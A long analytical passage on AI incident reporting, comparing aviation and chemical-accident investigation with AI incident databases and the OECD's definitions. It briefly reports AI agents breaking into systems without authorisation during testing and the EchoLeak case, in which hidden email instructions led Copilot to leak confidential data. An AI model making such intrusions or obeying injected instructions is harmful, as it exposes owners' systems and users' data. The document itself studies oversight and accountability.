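The most developed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Staff from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation, which hosts much open-source software development, announced it in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

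According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report when an AI system enters somebody else's system without authorisation or breaches confidential information. They would also report an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission, as well as certain near misses. The proposed timetable is:

- tell the affected organisations as soon as possible;
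- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate;
- give an update on repairs within 90 days.

Members would keep the prompts, the record of the agent's actions and the credentials it used. They would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation, so the rule would clearly cover the break-ins at Irregular.

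Both the Linux Foundation and Nvidia name NASA's ASRS as the model, but they describe it inaccurately. The Linux Foundation writes that ASRS was designed to analyse flight accidents, which are among the few events it excludes. An Nvidia vice president compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder whose data investigators can examine. Flight recorders are used by accident investigators, while ASRS analysts work mainly from written reports and telephone conversations. SAFE's evidence would be closer to an accident investigator's, though it would promise confidentiality much as ASRS does.

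The draft lacks two things that made ASRS work. Axios reports that the draft gives companies no formal safe harbour. It also has no public body in the role NASA plays for ASRS, because governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina, who supports the project, sees this as its main gap. He wants the reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, with narrow exceptions that the company involved does not decide alone.

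Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". This is weak evidence that the companies with most to report will join, since Nvidia helped to write the draft. The alliance launched in July 2026 without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). The railway programme similarly had many small members but none of the largest freight companies.

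An older proposal, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), did include a public host. It suggested that Congress set up a voluntary reporting hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards and does not enforce rules. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. Contributors could get earlier or fuller access to other companies' reports, which would give a firm worried about its rivals a reason to take part even without legal protection.

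McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents. Governments have collected and shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies broadly accept that this helps them, whereas collecting records of harm may add to powerful companies' legal bills. He welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, because it would define the disputed terms and start with voluntary reporting. The 2026 break-ins fit the security label well, but it doesn't cover cases such as a chatbot allegedly encouraging a teenager's suicide, where companies most fear being sued. Starting with security would therefore establish a reporting system but postpone the liability problem.

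### Mandatory, voluntary or both

Legally requiring reluctant companies to report incidents may backfire, as Wei and Heim (2025) explain in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. A scheme needs penalties to hold companies accountable, but people who expect a fine will not volunteer information to the agency that sets it, and a scheme meant for learning depends on that candour. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for accountability and learning. Participants in OECD workshops similarly worried that mandates would suppress reports of near misses.

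In March 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) had already proposed combining three reporting channels under common federal standards. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, other people in the field could report voluntarily, and the public and journalists could send in what they saw. The paper found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. The AI databases at the time relied on citizen reporting, which depended on volunteers and had obvious gaps. The United States also had no significant legislation on AI incident reporting. California and the EU now require reports of some serious cases.

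Aviation already combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, and the FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. The European rules suggest that regulators can require near-miss reports without punishing the people who file them, provided that the protection covers mandatory reports as well as voluntary ones.

GovAI's brief similarly recommends mandatory near-miss reports for AI, alongside its safe harbour pilot programmes. The mandate would be hard to enforce because a near miss inside a laboratory often has no outside witnesses, and the people most likely to know about it are the company's own engineers. NASA's system lets workers in that position report without their employer's permission, but GovAI's seven recommendations do not include an equivalent for AI.

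## What happens after a report, and does it make anyone safer?

A report improves safety only if someone works out what happened and someone with the power to make changes acts on the findings. In American aviation, different agencies do these two jobs. The investigation of a collision over Washington in January 2025 shows how thorough the first job can be. But pilots and controllers had been reporting close calls near the same airport for years before the collision, and those reports had achieved little.

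### From the wreckage to the recommendations

At about 8:48 pm on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The jet, American Airlines flight 5342, was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted helicopter path along the river.

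Every NTSB investigation goes through the same stages, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. The board decides to investigate, gathers facts, analyses them, adopts a report and then advocates for its recommendations. It tries to determine the probable cause within 12 to 24 months.

Investigators collect the recorders early because nobody can recreate the evidence they hold. They had the recorders from both aircraft within two days. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), a statement to Congress by the board's chairwoman, shows how a single recording could have misled them. Two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling" to runway 33, but the word "circling" is missing from the helicopter's voice recording. Seventeen seconds before the collision, he told the crew to pass behind the jet, but someone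 in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction. An investigator who had only the controller's side of the radio traffic might have concluded that the crew heard the instruction and ignored it.

The jet's recorders revealed another gap. Its collision-avoidance system sounded a "Traffic, traffic" alert about 20 seconds before impact but gave no instruction to climb or descend. Its designers had suppressed those instructions below 900 feet during descent to avoid false alarms near airports.

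The NTSB has about 400 employees and can't keep an expert on every engine and airframe, so it brings in outside organisations as "parties" to the investigation. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the FAA is a party by law, and the board chooses the others for their technical knowledge. Nobody in a legal or litigation role may take part. Parties help gather facts and check the factual reports, and they may submit their own view of the cause to a public file. They don't take part in the analysis or in writing the report.

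This system's weakness is that the organisations with the most expertise often have the most to lose. *Safety in the Skies*, a 2000 review of the board that its chairman requested from the research institute RAND, recommended strengthening the party process. In the Washington case the FAA was a party to an investigation of its own helicopter route and control tower. Homendy told Congress that the FAA had repeatedly failed to provide information the board asked for, or provided only some of it.

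Staff draft the report, and up to five board members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024). They voted on 27 January 2026, almost a year after the collision. The probable cause, quoted in Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, begins with the FAA's failures. The agency had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed its routes, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. A helicopter at the route's maximum height over the eastern shoreline would have passed about 75 feet below a jet approaching runway 33.

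NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) records that the members also approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and eight to the Army. The board had already acted on the most obvious danger in March 2025, when it issued two urgent recommendations. Within three days, the FAA removed that stretch of Route 4 from its charts.

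The board tracks each recommendation with a status. It marked the closure of the route "Closed—Exceeds Recommended Action". The other urgent recommendation, for an alternative helicopter route, was still "Open—Acceptable Response" a year after the accident. These labels let outsiders see which advice a regulator has taken and which it has not acted on.

### Why investigators don't make the rules

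The NTSB cannot order the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer to do anything. Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* explains that Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because regulators might become part of an investigation. The FAA did become part of the investigation into the Washington collision. If it had conducted that investigation, it would have been judging its own charts, controllers and decision to leave the route where it was.

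The drawback of this independence is that a regulator can decline the advice. The NTSB had already argued for cockpit equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast, but flight 5342 did not have it. In a simulation, such a system first alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The board has now recommended this equipment again.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) works on the same principle, making recommendations but issuing no citations (ASSP's *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding*, 2026). In September 2026, it explained an explosion that had happened fifteen months earlier at Shell's plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. Valves had opened inadvertently and let flammable gas flow back into a furnace, leading to the evacuation of workers and $95 million in damage (gHale, 2026, *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*). The board had eight investigations open at the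 end of fiscal year 2025, one of its largest caseloads in recent years, according to CSB's *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026).

When the paper-mill tank in Longview, Washington, ruptured in May 2026, the CSB sent a team even as the president's budget proposed to end the board's funding. *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster* (Sherwood, 2026) reports that this was the sixth such proposal since 2017. The White House called the board an unconstitutional independent agency that duplicated the work of the EPA and OSHA. CSB staff replied that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters. In its claim of duplication, the White House overlooked the reason for separating the NTSB from the FAA. Agencies that write and enforce rules, as the EPA and OSHA do, are badly placed to judge whether those rules, or their own inspections,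 contributed to an accident.

Congress had rejected the earlier proposals. In January 2026 it gave the CSB $14 million to last until 30 September (Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*). Some Republicans in Congress wanted to keep the board the following year but cut its funding by more than 40%. In August, the American Action Forum expected a stopgap law to fund the government past the September deadline (*A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*). The president had left three of the board's five seats empty. At Longview, workers were still dismantling the tank and preserving evidence in late November (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026, *Nippon Dynawave Details Probe into Fatal Longview Mill Incident*).

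CSB investigations generally take six to 18 months, so one that starts in May can easily outlast its funding. An AI investigation board set up the same way would be independent of the regulator but would still depend on Congress for funding every autumn.

### What an AI investigator would need

Besides sorting the causes of AI agent incidents, Ezell and colleagues list the evidence that would help someone to find them. It consists of activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. Much of it has a counterpart in the Washington investigation:

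| Evidence in Washington | What it helped to establish | Counterpart for an AI agent | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's radio messages | What the crew was told | User's prompt and developer's standing instructions | Developer or deployer |
| Cockpit voice recorder | What the crew heard and said | Everything the model received, and its written reasoning | Developer or deployer |
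| Flight data recorder | What the aircraft did and which alerts came on | Actions, tool calls and the output of safety filters | Developer or deployer; partly the owner of the system it acted on |
| Maintenance records | Whether the equipment was sound | Model version, settings and a log of recent changes | Developer |
| Route charts and procedures | What people believed was allowed | Tool instructions, permissions and account settings | Tool provider, deployer or user |

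One of Ezell and colleagues' examples closely resembles the blocked radio message. A programming agent fails to fix a bug because the software around the model never showed it all the error messages. The model's answer would look careless to anyone who had the full error log but not the shortened version the model received. An investigator therefore needs separate logs from the model and from each component around it.

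Users hold some of the evidence. They may be the only ones who know which accounts they gave the agent access to, or which software was installed on their computer. If an agent works through a browser, its log may consist of snapshots that cannot show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-sharing policy in an earlier session.

Public information does not fully explain EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the published advisories that the filters had missed the malicious email, but not why the model followed the instructions. It may have treated the hidden text as a request from the user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and followed it anyway. Better filtering might be enough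 in the first case, but the second would also call for changes to the model. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but without the logs an outsider cannot tell whether the fix addressed the underlying cause.

AI companies also delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. These limits protect privacy. But one of Anthropic's break-ins during testing happened in January 2026, and its staff didn't find it until August. If that had happened in a customer's account under the default policy, the logs could have been deleted months before the break-in was found. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent can spend money or reach sensitive accounts, even if nobody has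 reported a problem.

An AI investigator who has the original model version, settings and inputs can run the agent again and change one thing at a time, whereas the NTSB could simulate the Washington collision but not repeat it with the same people. Anthropic learned more from such reruns than from reading what its models had written about their own beliefs. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions, so a reasoning log is weaker evidence than flight recorder data.

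Replays require access to the model, which the developer controls. Ezell and colleagues propose secure programmes that would let investigators work on a company's premises or through a special connection. A version of the party system could help. The developer would supply engineers and check the facts, but its lawyers would take no part and somebody else would write the analysis. Anthropic wrote its own analysis of the break-ins and later had to revise it. An outside board might have made the same mistake at first, but readers would not have had to wonder whether the company preferred its original answer.

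### What companies say once the press has the story

The AI Incident Database has tried to get this kind of information by asking for it. Since 2023 its editors have tagged official responses, in which a company responsible for an AI system publicly acknowledges an incident and, ideally, explains it. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025, *From Incidents to Insights*) downloaded all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025 and read those tagged as official responses.

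Editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents as responses, but only five met the database's own definition of a response. The rest were mostly quotations that journalists or regulators had obtained from a company, or reactions from victims, parents and lawmakers. None of the five had enough technical detail for another developer to learn from.

The genuine responses came after incidents that nobody could plausibly deny. Microsoft published a blog post when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages on Twitter. The maker of a shopping-centre security robot that hit a 16-month-old boy issued what it called a field incident report. Google admitted that its Gemini chatbot had produced inaccurate historical pictures. All three companies promised to improve, but none explained what would change.

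The indirect statements often shifted the blame. When a hospital found that a sepsis prediction tool made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for the tool's developer pointed out that customers could adjust the model themselves. That may have been relevant, and an NTSB investigator would have wanted to know who had adjusted what, but the quotation in a news story didn't establish whether any adjustments had contributed to the errors.

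Richards and colleagues expected companies to respond more often when everyone knew who was responsible, but found some evidence of the opposite. One organisation had both developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Cases with no known developer or deployer, most of them involving deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all incidents and 29% of those with responses. In those cases, people other than the developer or deployer responded. For example, after fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, parents organised, the police investigated and members of Congress reintroduced a bill.

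These percentages describe the database, and Richards and colleagues don't generalize beyond it. Its reports come almost entirely from English-language media, and a few prolific editors submitted many of them. The groups are also small, since a third of 48 incidents is only 16. These limitations are a weaker explanation for the near absence of useful company responses, because the editors had been looking for such responses.

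One exception, the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, supports the case for investigators. Richards and colleagues point to a study of the crash by Carl Macrae, who identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones. He could identify them because the crash was a transport accident, and public bodies had investigated it and published their findings.

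### Did reporting make flying safer?

The AI Incident Database's main evidence for copying aviation is an 81-fold fall in deaths since 1970. This matches a widely circulated comparison of worldwide airline deaths, which fell from about 3,200 per trillion passenger-kilometres in 1970 to about 40 in 2019, a factor of roughly 80. The result depends a good deal on the years chosen, because airline deaths peaked in the early 1970s and a single crash can sharply raise deaths in an otherwise good year. The Washington crash, which killed 67 people, was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

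The claim that databases caused much of the improvement has weaker support. Richards and colleagues repeat it, citing McGregor's founding paper for the AI Incident Database. That paper proposed a database for AI and did not measure the effect of aviation databases.

Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, regulators tightened certification, airlines trained crews in simulators, and cockpits gained warnings of terrain and other aircraft. Some of these changes came from investigations, so they aren't all rival explanations. The FAA, for example, ordered airlines to install ground-proximity warnings soon after the TWA crash near Dulles in 1974. Reporting works mostly by helping people decide what to build, forbid or teach, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of those changes, even in principle. A fair test would compare airlines that flew similar aircraft but adopted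 reporting at different times.

Accidents are now too rare to make such a test easy. ICAO counted 2.56 accidents per million departures of scheduled commercial flights in 2024, up from 1.87 in 2023. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported a lower 2024 rate of 1.13 per million flights, largely because it leaves out accidents that injure someone without badly damaging the aircraft. About ten of the accidents ICAO counted in 2024 were fatal. A count of ten varies by chance by about three (the square root of ten) in either direction, so if a new reporting scheme prevented one fatal accident a year, nobody could detect the change in the annual figures.

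Chemical accidents in Europe also seem to have become less common. The eMARS totals average 28 major accidents a year for 2000 to 2014 and between 15 and 16 a year for 2019 to 2022, a fall of nearly half. But some reports from the later period had not yet arrived, the notification criteria had changed, and the United Kingdom had left the EU. The database also existed throughout both periods, so the figures don't compare accident rates with and without reporting.

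Cybersecurity offers a better test, because American states passed laws on reporting data breaches in different years. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, the legal scholar Aniket Kesari compared rates of identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission across states as these laws took effect. Laws that made companies notify a state regulator cut complaints by about 10%. Laws that only required companies to tell their customers had little effect. Laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches were followed by about 4% more complaints.

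A comparison between states is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after figure for a whole industry. But a complaint is also a kind of report, and people who learn of a breach may be more likely to complain, which could explain some of the 4% rise. Still, the finding suggests that reporting helps when it reaches an official who can act on it, and that requiring reports of everything may do harm.

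### Warnings that nobody acted on

The Washington collision supports the first of those lessons. A military helicopter and a regional jet had nearly collided in the same area in 2013. A working group of the tower's controllers then proposed moving or removing that section of Route 4, and made further proposals in later years. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because its charting rules reserved hotspots for aircraft on the ground.

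The controllers filed 520 voluntary, confidential reports about the airport between 2011 and August 2023. An automated FAA system that looks for risky situations produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed these automated reports mainly for rule violations and classified none as a near midair collision. They did not normally search the voluntary reports.

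The Army lacked hazard reports as well as people to read them. Pilots in the helicopter's brigade had filed none in the year before the accident. They don't seem to have been afraid to speak up, since investigators found a generally non-punitive climate in their unit.

Helicopters near the airport regularly set off collision alerts in airliners, and the helicopter pilots never knew about them. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been setting off these alerts, it changed its procedures, which suggests that the information could have helped. The NTSB now wants the FAA to tell everyone involved in such an event while the data are still available.

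### Why a pile of reports is not a rate

Pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport to the voluntary programme that the NTSB examined most closely. The board could compare this figure with radar-based data, which is rarely possible. Helicopters and airliners passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of 390 times a month. On two of the helicopter routes, they came within 500 feet of each other 5.6 times a month.

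Pilots in that programme reported about one in 260 encounters under the wider definition and roughly a quarter under the narrower one. Neither figure is a true reporting rate, because the datasets cover different areas and periods, other programmes also received reports, and many of the encounters under the wider definition were probably routine. But nobody could have calculated either figure from the 18 reports alone.

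People report some events far more reliably than others, so a fixed correction factor would not solve the problem. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA hears of 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft. A bird strike often leaves a dent and embarrasses nobody, whereas a near miss leaves no physical evidence and one of the pilots may not notice it.

To turn a count into a rate, an analyst also needs a measure of exposure, the amount of activity that could have produced the events. Airlines use departures, hours or passenger-kilometres, and oil companies use hours worked. The choice of measure affects how safe an operator looks. An airline with many short flights looks worse per kilometre than per departure, because a short flight has as many take-offs and landings as a long one.

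The AI Incident Database has no measure of exposure, such as miles driven or number of users. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, and big technology companies were involved in 35% of all incidents. Without exposure data, we can't tell whether these companies' products are more dangerous than others or only more common and more newsworthy.

The number of queries is the obvious measure of exposure for a chatbot, though it gives a request for a recipe the same weight as a conversation about suicide. For agents, hours of operation would be better, and the number of actions that can change something outside the test or the user's computer, such as sending emails or running commands, would be better still. An agent that only reads documents would then add nothing to the total.

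The rate of Anthropic's break-ins depends heavily on this choice. It was about one in 23,500 among the test runs that might have reached the internet, and one in 69 million among the roughly 481 million transcripts that the company searched later. Both figures are correct, but the second includes a vast number of runs that had nothing to do with hacking, and a company that wanted to look safe would prefer it. A regulator would have to choose the measure before the events happened and get the totals from the developers, who could report them confidentially or in broad ranges if they consider them commercially sensitive.

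### The disputed pyramid

Safety managers have long used a shortcut that seems to avoid some of these difficulties. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. In 1969 another insurance specialist, Frank Bird, studied some 1.75 million reports and arrived at a ratio of one serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. People usually draw these figures as a pyramid, and many have concluded that reducing the events at the bottom will reduce the deaths at the top in proportion.

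Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, became the best-known critic of this idea. He could not find Heinrich's original records, so nobody can check the ratio, and he showed that Heinrich's account of what it described changed between editions. Manuele also argued that serious injuries often have different causes from minor ones. BP's Texas City refinery is the standard example. Managers there paid close attention to personal injury rates, but these were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, because preventing slips and cut fingers does not stop a distillation tower from overfilling. An overfilled tower led to the explosion that killed 15 workers there in 2005.

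Another problem is that the shape of the pyramid in the Washington data depends on where the analyst draws the lines. For the period from January 2018 to February 2025, the NTSB counted 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet on the two helicopter routes and 348 within 500 feet, and there was one collision. A cutoff of 2,000 feet would make the base wider. On the day before the collision, the same data would have shown hundreds of near misses and no accident, which anyone who trusted the ratio could have taken as proof that the routes were safe.

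When near misses and accidents share a mechanism, frequent near misses are still a good reason to look for it, whatever the ratio between the two. Two aircraft within 500 feet of each other are close to a collision in a way that a worker with a cut finger is not close to an explosion. The NTSB therefore wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively and publish where such encounters occur, so that analysts can find clusters.

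A combined count of wrong answers, offensive pictures and attempted break-ins is unlikely to predict an AI catastrophe. A count of agents' attempts to enter systems without permission is a better candidate, because failed and successful attempts begin the same way. Analysts would need to count the attempts from logs, because a rise in voluntary reports from companies might only mean that someone had started looking.

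## What did AI incident databases take from these models?

Editors and language models build the public AI databases from news articles, court filings and company statements, and the databases hold very few logs. The AI Incident Database took its purpose and some of its vocabulary from aviation, but much of its working design comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list of software flaws. The OECD, which runs a second database, reviewed aviation's test of how close an event came to an accident but did not adopt it. Neither database adopted anything like the chemical industry's release quantities.

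### Many reports, one number

The AI Incident Database separates reports from incidents. A report is a published document, such as a news article, and an incident is a numbered record that covers one event and links all the reports about it. McGregor's example in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* is incident 3, the crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners, which had 18 reports. He wanted several reports per incident because people often disagree about what went wrong, as they did in the Boeing case about how much the technology and the people each contributed.

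When reports of an incident disagree, the database's editors keep the accounts side by side, whereas an accident investigator would try to settle the disagreement. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* reproduces two reports about a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. According to one headline, 54 workers needed treatment, and according to the other, 24 went to hospital. Both can be true, but the database's summary includes only the second figure.

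McGregor took full-text search and filterable fields from the NTSB's aviation database, along with the idea of storing near-accidents as well as accidents. He took from CVE the practice of giving each entry a permanent number that anyone can cite. CVE also suited AI, which is used in every industry, because it covers software wherever people use it, while the aviation database serves one industry. The use of press reports came from neither model. Several people already kept lists of AI failures in online documents, and some of them supplied many of the first entries.

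CVE was also a model for dividing the work. It supplies identifiers, and other groups attach severity scores and analysis to them. This suited the Partnership on AI, whose members found it hard to agree. In 2018 one of its working groups discussed endorsing a Google competition meant to reduce bias in image recognition, but the idea failed because members disagreed about whether anyone should improve image recognition of people at all. A single official classification of AI failures would probably have failed in the same way, so McGregor let each outside group add its own classification scheme, or taxonomy.

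Two of these taxonomies have lasted. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts incidents by type of harm. The other, called Goals, Methods and Failures, records technical causes. Under the AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), any new scheme should come from people with established expertise and describe incidents "without blaming implicated parties", a rule similar to the NTSB's. But the outside groups have never kept up with the number of incidents. In 2024 the database held more than 750, of which 214 had CSET's classifications and 188 had the technical ones, so a search by technical cause could cover only about a quarter of the collection.

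The editors follow Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), whose second version came out on 1 October. For each incident, they write a title and a neutral paragraph of about 500 characters, and name the developer, the deployer, the system and whoever suffered harm. They don't judge whether an allegation is true, so many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

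### Incidents, issues and variants

By 2022 the review queue was filling with reports that described no harmful event. McGregor and colleagues give the example of a study showing that small changes to a street sign could fool an image recognition system. Nobody had yet used the trick on a real road, so there was no incident to record. They proposed three categories:

- An incident is an "alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated".
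- An issue is an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected".
- A variant is an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database.

The distinction between AI issues and AI incidents follows one in computer security, between a flaw in a web server's software and an event in which a server exposes private data. McGregor and colleagues also cited aviation's distinction between accidents and incidents, but that parallel is weaker. An aviation incident is less serious than an accident but is still an event, whereas an AI issue need not involve any event, so it is closer to a hazard.

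The editors' hardest example was at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used on Palestinians at checkpoints. The editors had held the reports back because nobody had documented a misidentification. They could have treated the system's existence as a harm to privacy and to freedom from discrimination. But the database only counts harms that would not have occurred without AI, and some Palestinians might argue that the checkpoint's human operators would do the same harm without the cameras. The editors could keep the reports in the database without settling that argument by classing them as issues.

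Under this approach, a surveillance system that identifies everyone correctly might never produce an incident, even if people object to being watched. The OECD's later definition counts human rights violations as harm, so an analyst using it could class the same surveillance as an incident. Atherton and McGregor's guide now lists interference with civil liberties among the harms, which seems to give editors more discretion than they had in 2022.

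Variants are used for incidents that repeat. If the checkpoint system did misidentify people, each mistake would have the same cause and do similar harm, and the editors could not write a full record for every one. They would give the first a number and record the rest as its variants. The proposed identifier has the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#, where the namespace identifies the organisation that issued the number. If the first misidentification were incident 500, it would be AIID:500, and variant 12 would be AIID:500.12.

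This scheme works less well for a fault that several companies share. If two developers' models escape through the same misconfigured test network, the escapes don't count as variants of each other because the models are different systems. A variant's number also depends on which incident somebody recorded first, whereas a CVE number identifies the flaw itself.

### How the OECD gave up the near miss

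The OECD worked on its definitions at about the same time. McGregor advised its experts, and Kevin Paeth, one of his co-authors in 2022, did early research and drafting for them.

At workshops in 2022, the experts agreed that they needed to capture events in which AI nearly caused harm. The working version that Perset and colleagues reproduced in their 2023 stocktaking had four tiers: hazard, near miss, incident and serious incident. A serious incident meant bodily injury or death. They quoted the European aviation regulation's test of a "high probability of an accident" and suggested a similar category, "serious hazard", for cases with a high probability of a serious AI incident. But they worried that severity terms without numbers would be "vague and subjective", and that numerical thresholds would be arbitrary and hard to compare between countries.

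Perset and Aranda's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) has no separate tier for near misses. They count as hazards because they are events that could have led to an AI incident. The definitions are now:

| Term | OECD definition, 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | The same, where the result could plausibly be a serious AI incident or a disaster |
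| AI incident | An event or circumstance in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human or other protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment |
| Serious AI incident | The same kinds of harm in a severe form, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure |
| AI disaster | A serious AI incident that disrupts a community and may exceed its ability to cope |

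In this scheme, "serious" refers only to how bad the harm is or could be. The stocktaking had suggested requiring a high probability for a serious hazard, but here serious harm need only be plausible. An analyst still has to judge probability to decide what is plausible. The threshold is lower than aviation's but no easier to measure, and once an event has passed it, the definitions don't distinguish a narrow escape from a remote danger. Perset and Aranda also let each country decide what counts as serious.

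Aviation kept the harder test. Investigators still disagree when they apply it, but they can investigate the worst near misses first.

The AI Incident Database, meanwhile, kept a rule much like the one the OECD gave up. In Atherton and McGregor's guide, an event is a near harm if it could readily have caused harm and something outside the AI system prevented it. A safeguard that worked as designed does not count. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near harm and therefore an incident. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't. The three approaches treat such cases very differently:

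| Event | By analogy with aviation | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot nearly hits someone before a worker cuts the power | Serious incident, if only luck or a last defence remained | Incident | Hazard |
| The robot detects the fault and stops itself, with other safeguards unused | Incident | Usually not an incident | Hazard |
| The robot is on sale with a known defect, and nothing has happened | Hazard | Issue | Hazard |

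If the robot could kill somebody, all three cases would be serious hazards under the OECD's definitions.

The database's rule also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system in the San Francisco landing were only the arriving aircraft, the controller who ordered it to climb would be an outside influence, and the landing would be a near harm. If the system included the control tower and its alarm, a built-in safeguard would have worked as designed, and the landing would probably not qualify. A developer that wanted fewer incidents on record could describe its human monitors as part of the system.

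### Twenty-nine fields

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), Perset and colleagues set out what an incident report should contain. They began with 88 possible fields from four sources: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, AI classification scheme and product recall portal. They kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of these sources and added 19 others. None of the four sources is an aviation or chemical system, so any influence from aviation came mostly through the AI Incident Database.

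Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description;
- how the AI system relates to the incident, for example as a direct cause, a contributing factor or a failure to act;
- who is submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity, on the scale from hazard to disaster;
- the type of harm.

The optional fields include the date, the country, the name and version of the AI system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it. Someone could therefore submit a complete report that an AI system damaged a person's finances without naming the system or saying when it happened. These fields are optional because anyone can use the form, and a person whose loan application fails may not know which model the bank used. But a regulator that adopted the form for companies would need to make them mandatory, and Perset and colleagues expect some users to make such changes.

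One optional field is for steps to reproduce the incident. Software engineers ask for these in bug reports, but an airline could not provide them for a collision. Another field records how widely the system was in use, from a pilot project to deployment across several sectors or countries. This is the closest the framework comes to measuring exposure, but the categories are too broad to be used to calculate a rate. A third field records the numbers of deaths, injuries and people affected, as well as economic losses. The US Chemical Safety Board's rule is similarly based on harm rather than the quantity of a substance released.

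### Incidents from the news

The OECD's monitor applies these definitions to press coverage. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it has worked like this since November 2024:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an event. The monitor receives about 1,000 AI-related events a day.
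2. A small language model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models also classify each article, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and other fields, using three articles from different outlets.
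5. Software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

In the third step, the OECD classifies an event by whether most articles about it describe actual harm. An event that hurt someone could therefore be classified as a hazard if most reporters wrote about what might have happened. The OECD does not check the articles' accuracy.

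The monitor collects articles about an event for four days. Later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event", so an article about a lawsuit or a company's correction two months later could appear as a new incident. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, an editor would attach both to the original incident. Editors do this matching by hand, and *Automating AI Failure Tracking* proposes software that would give them a ranked list of likely matches. Matching on the full description as well as the headline improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points.

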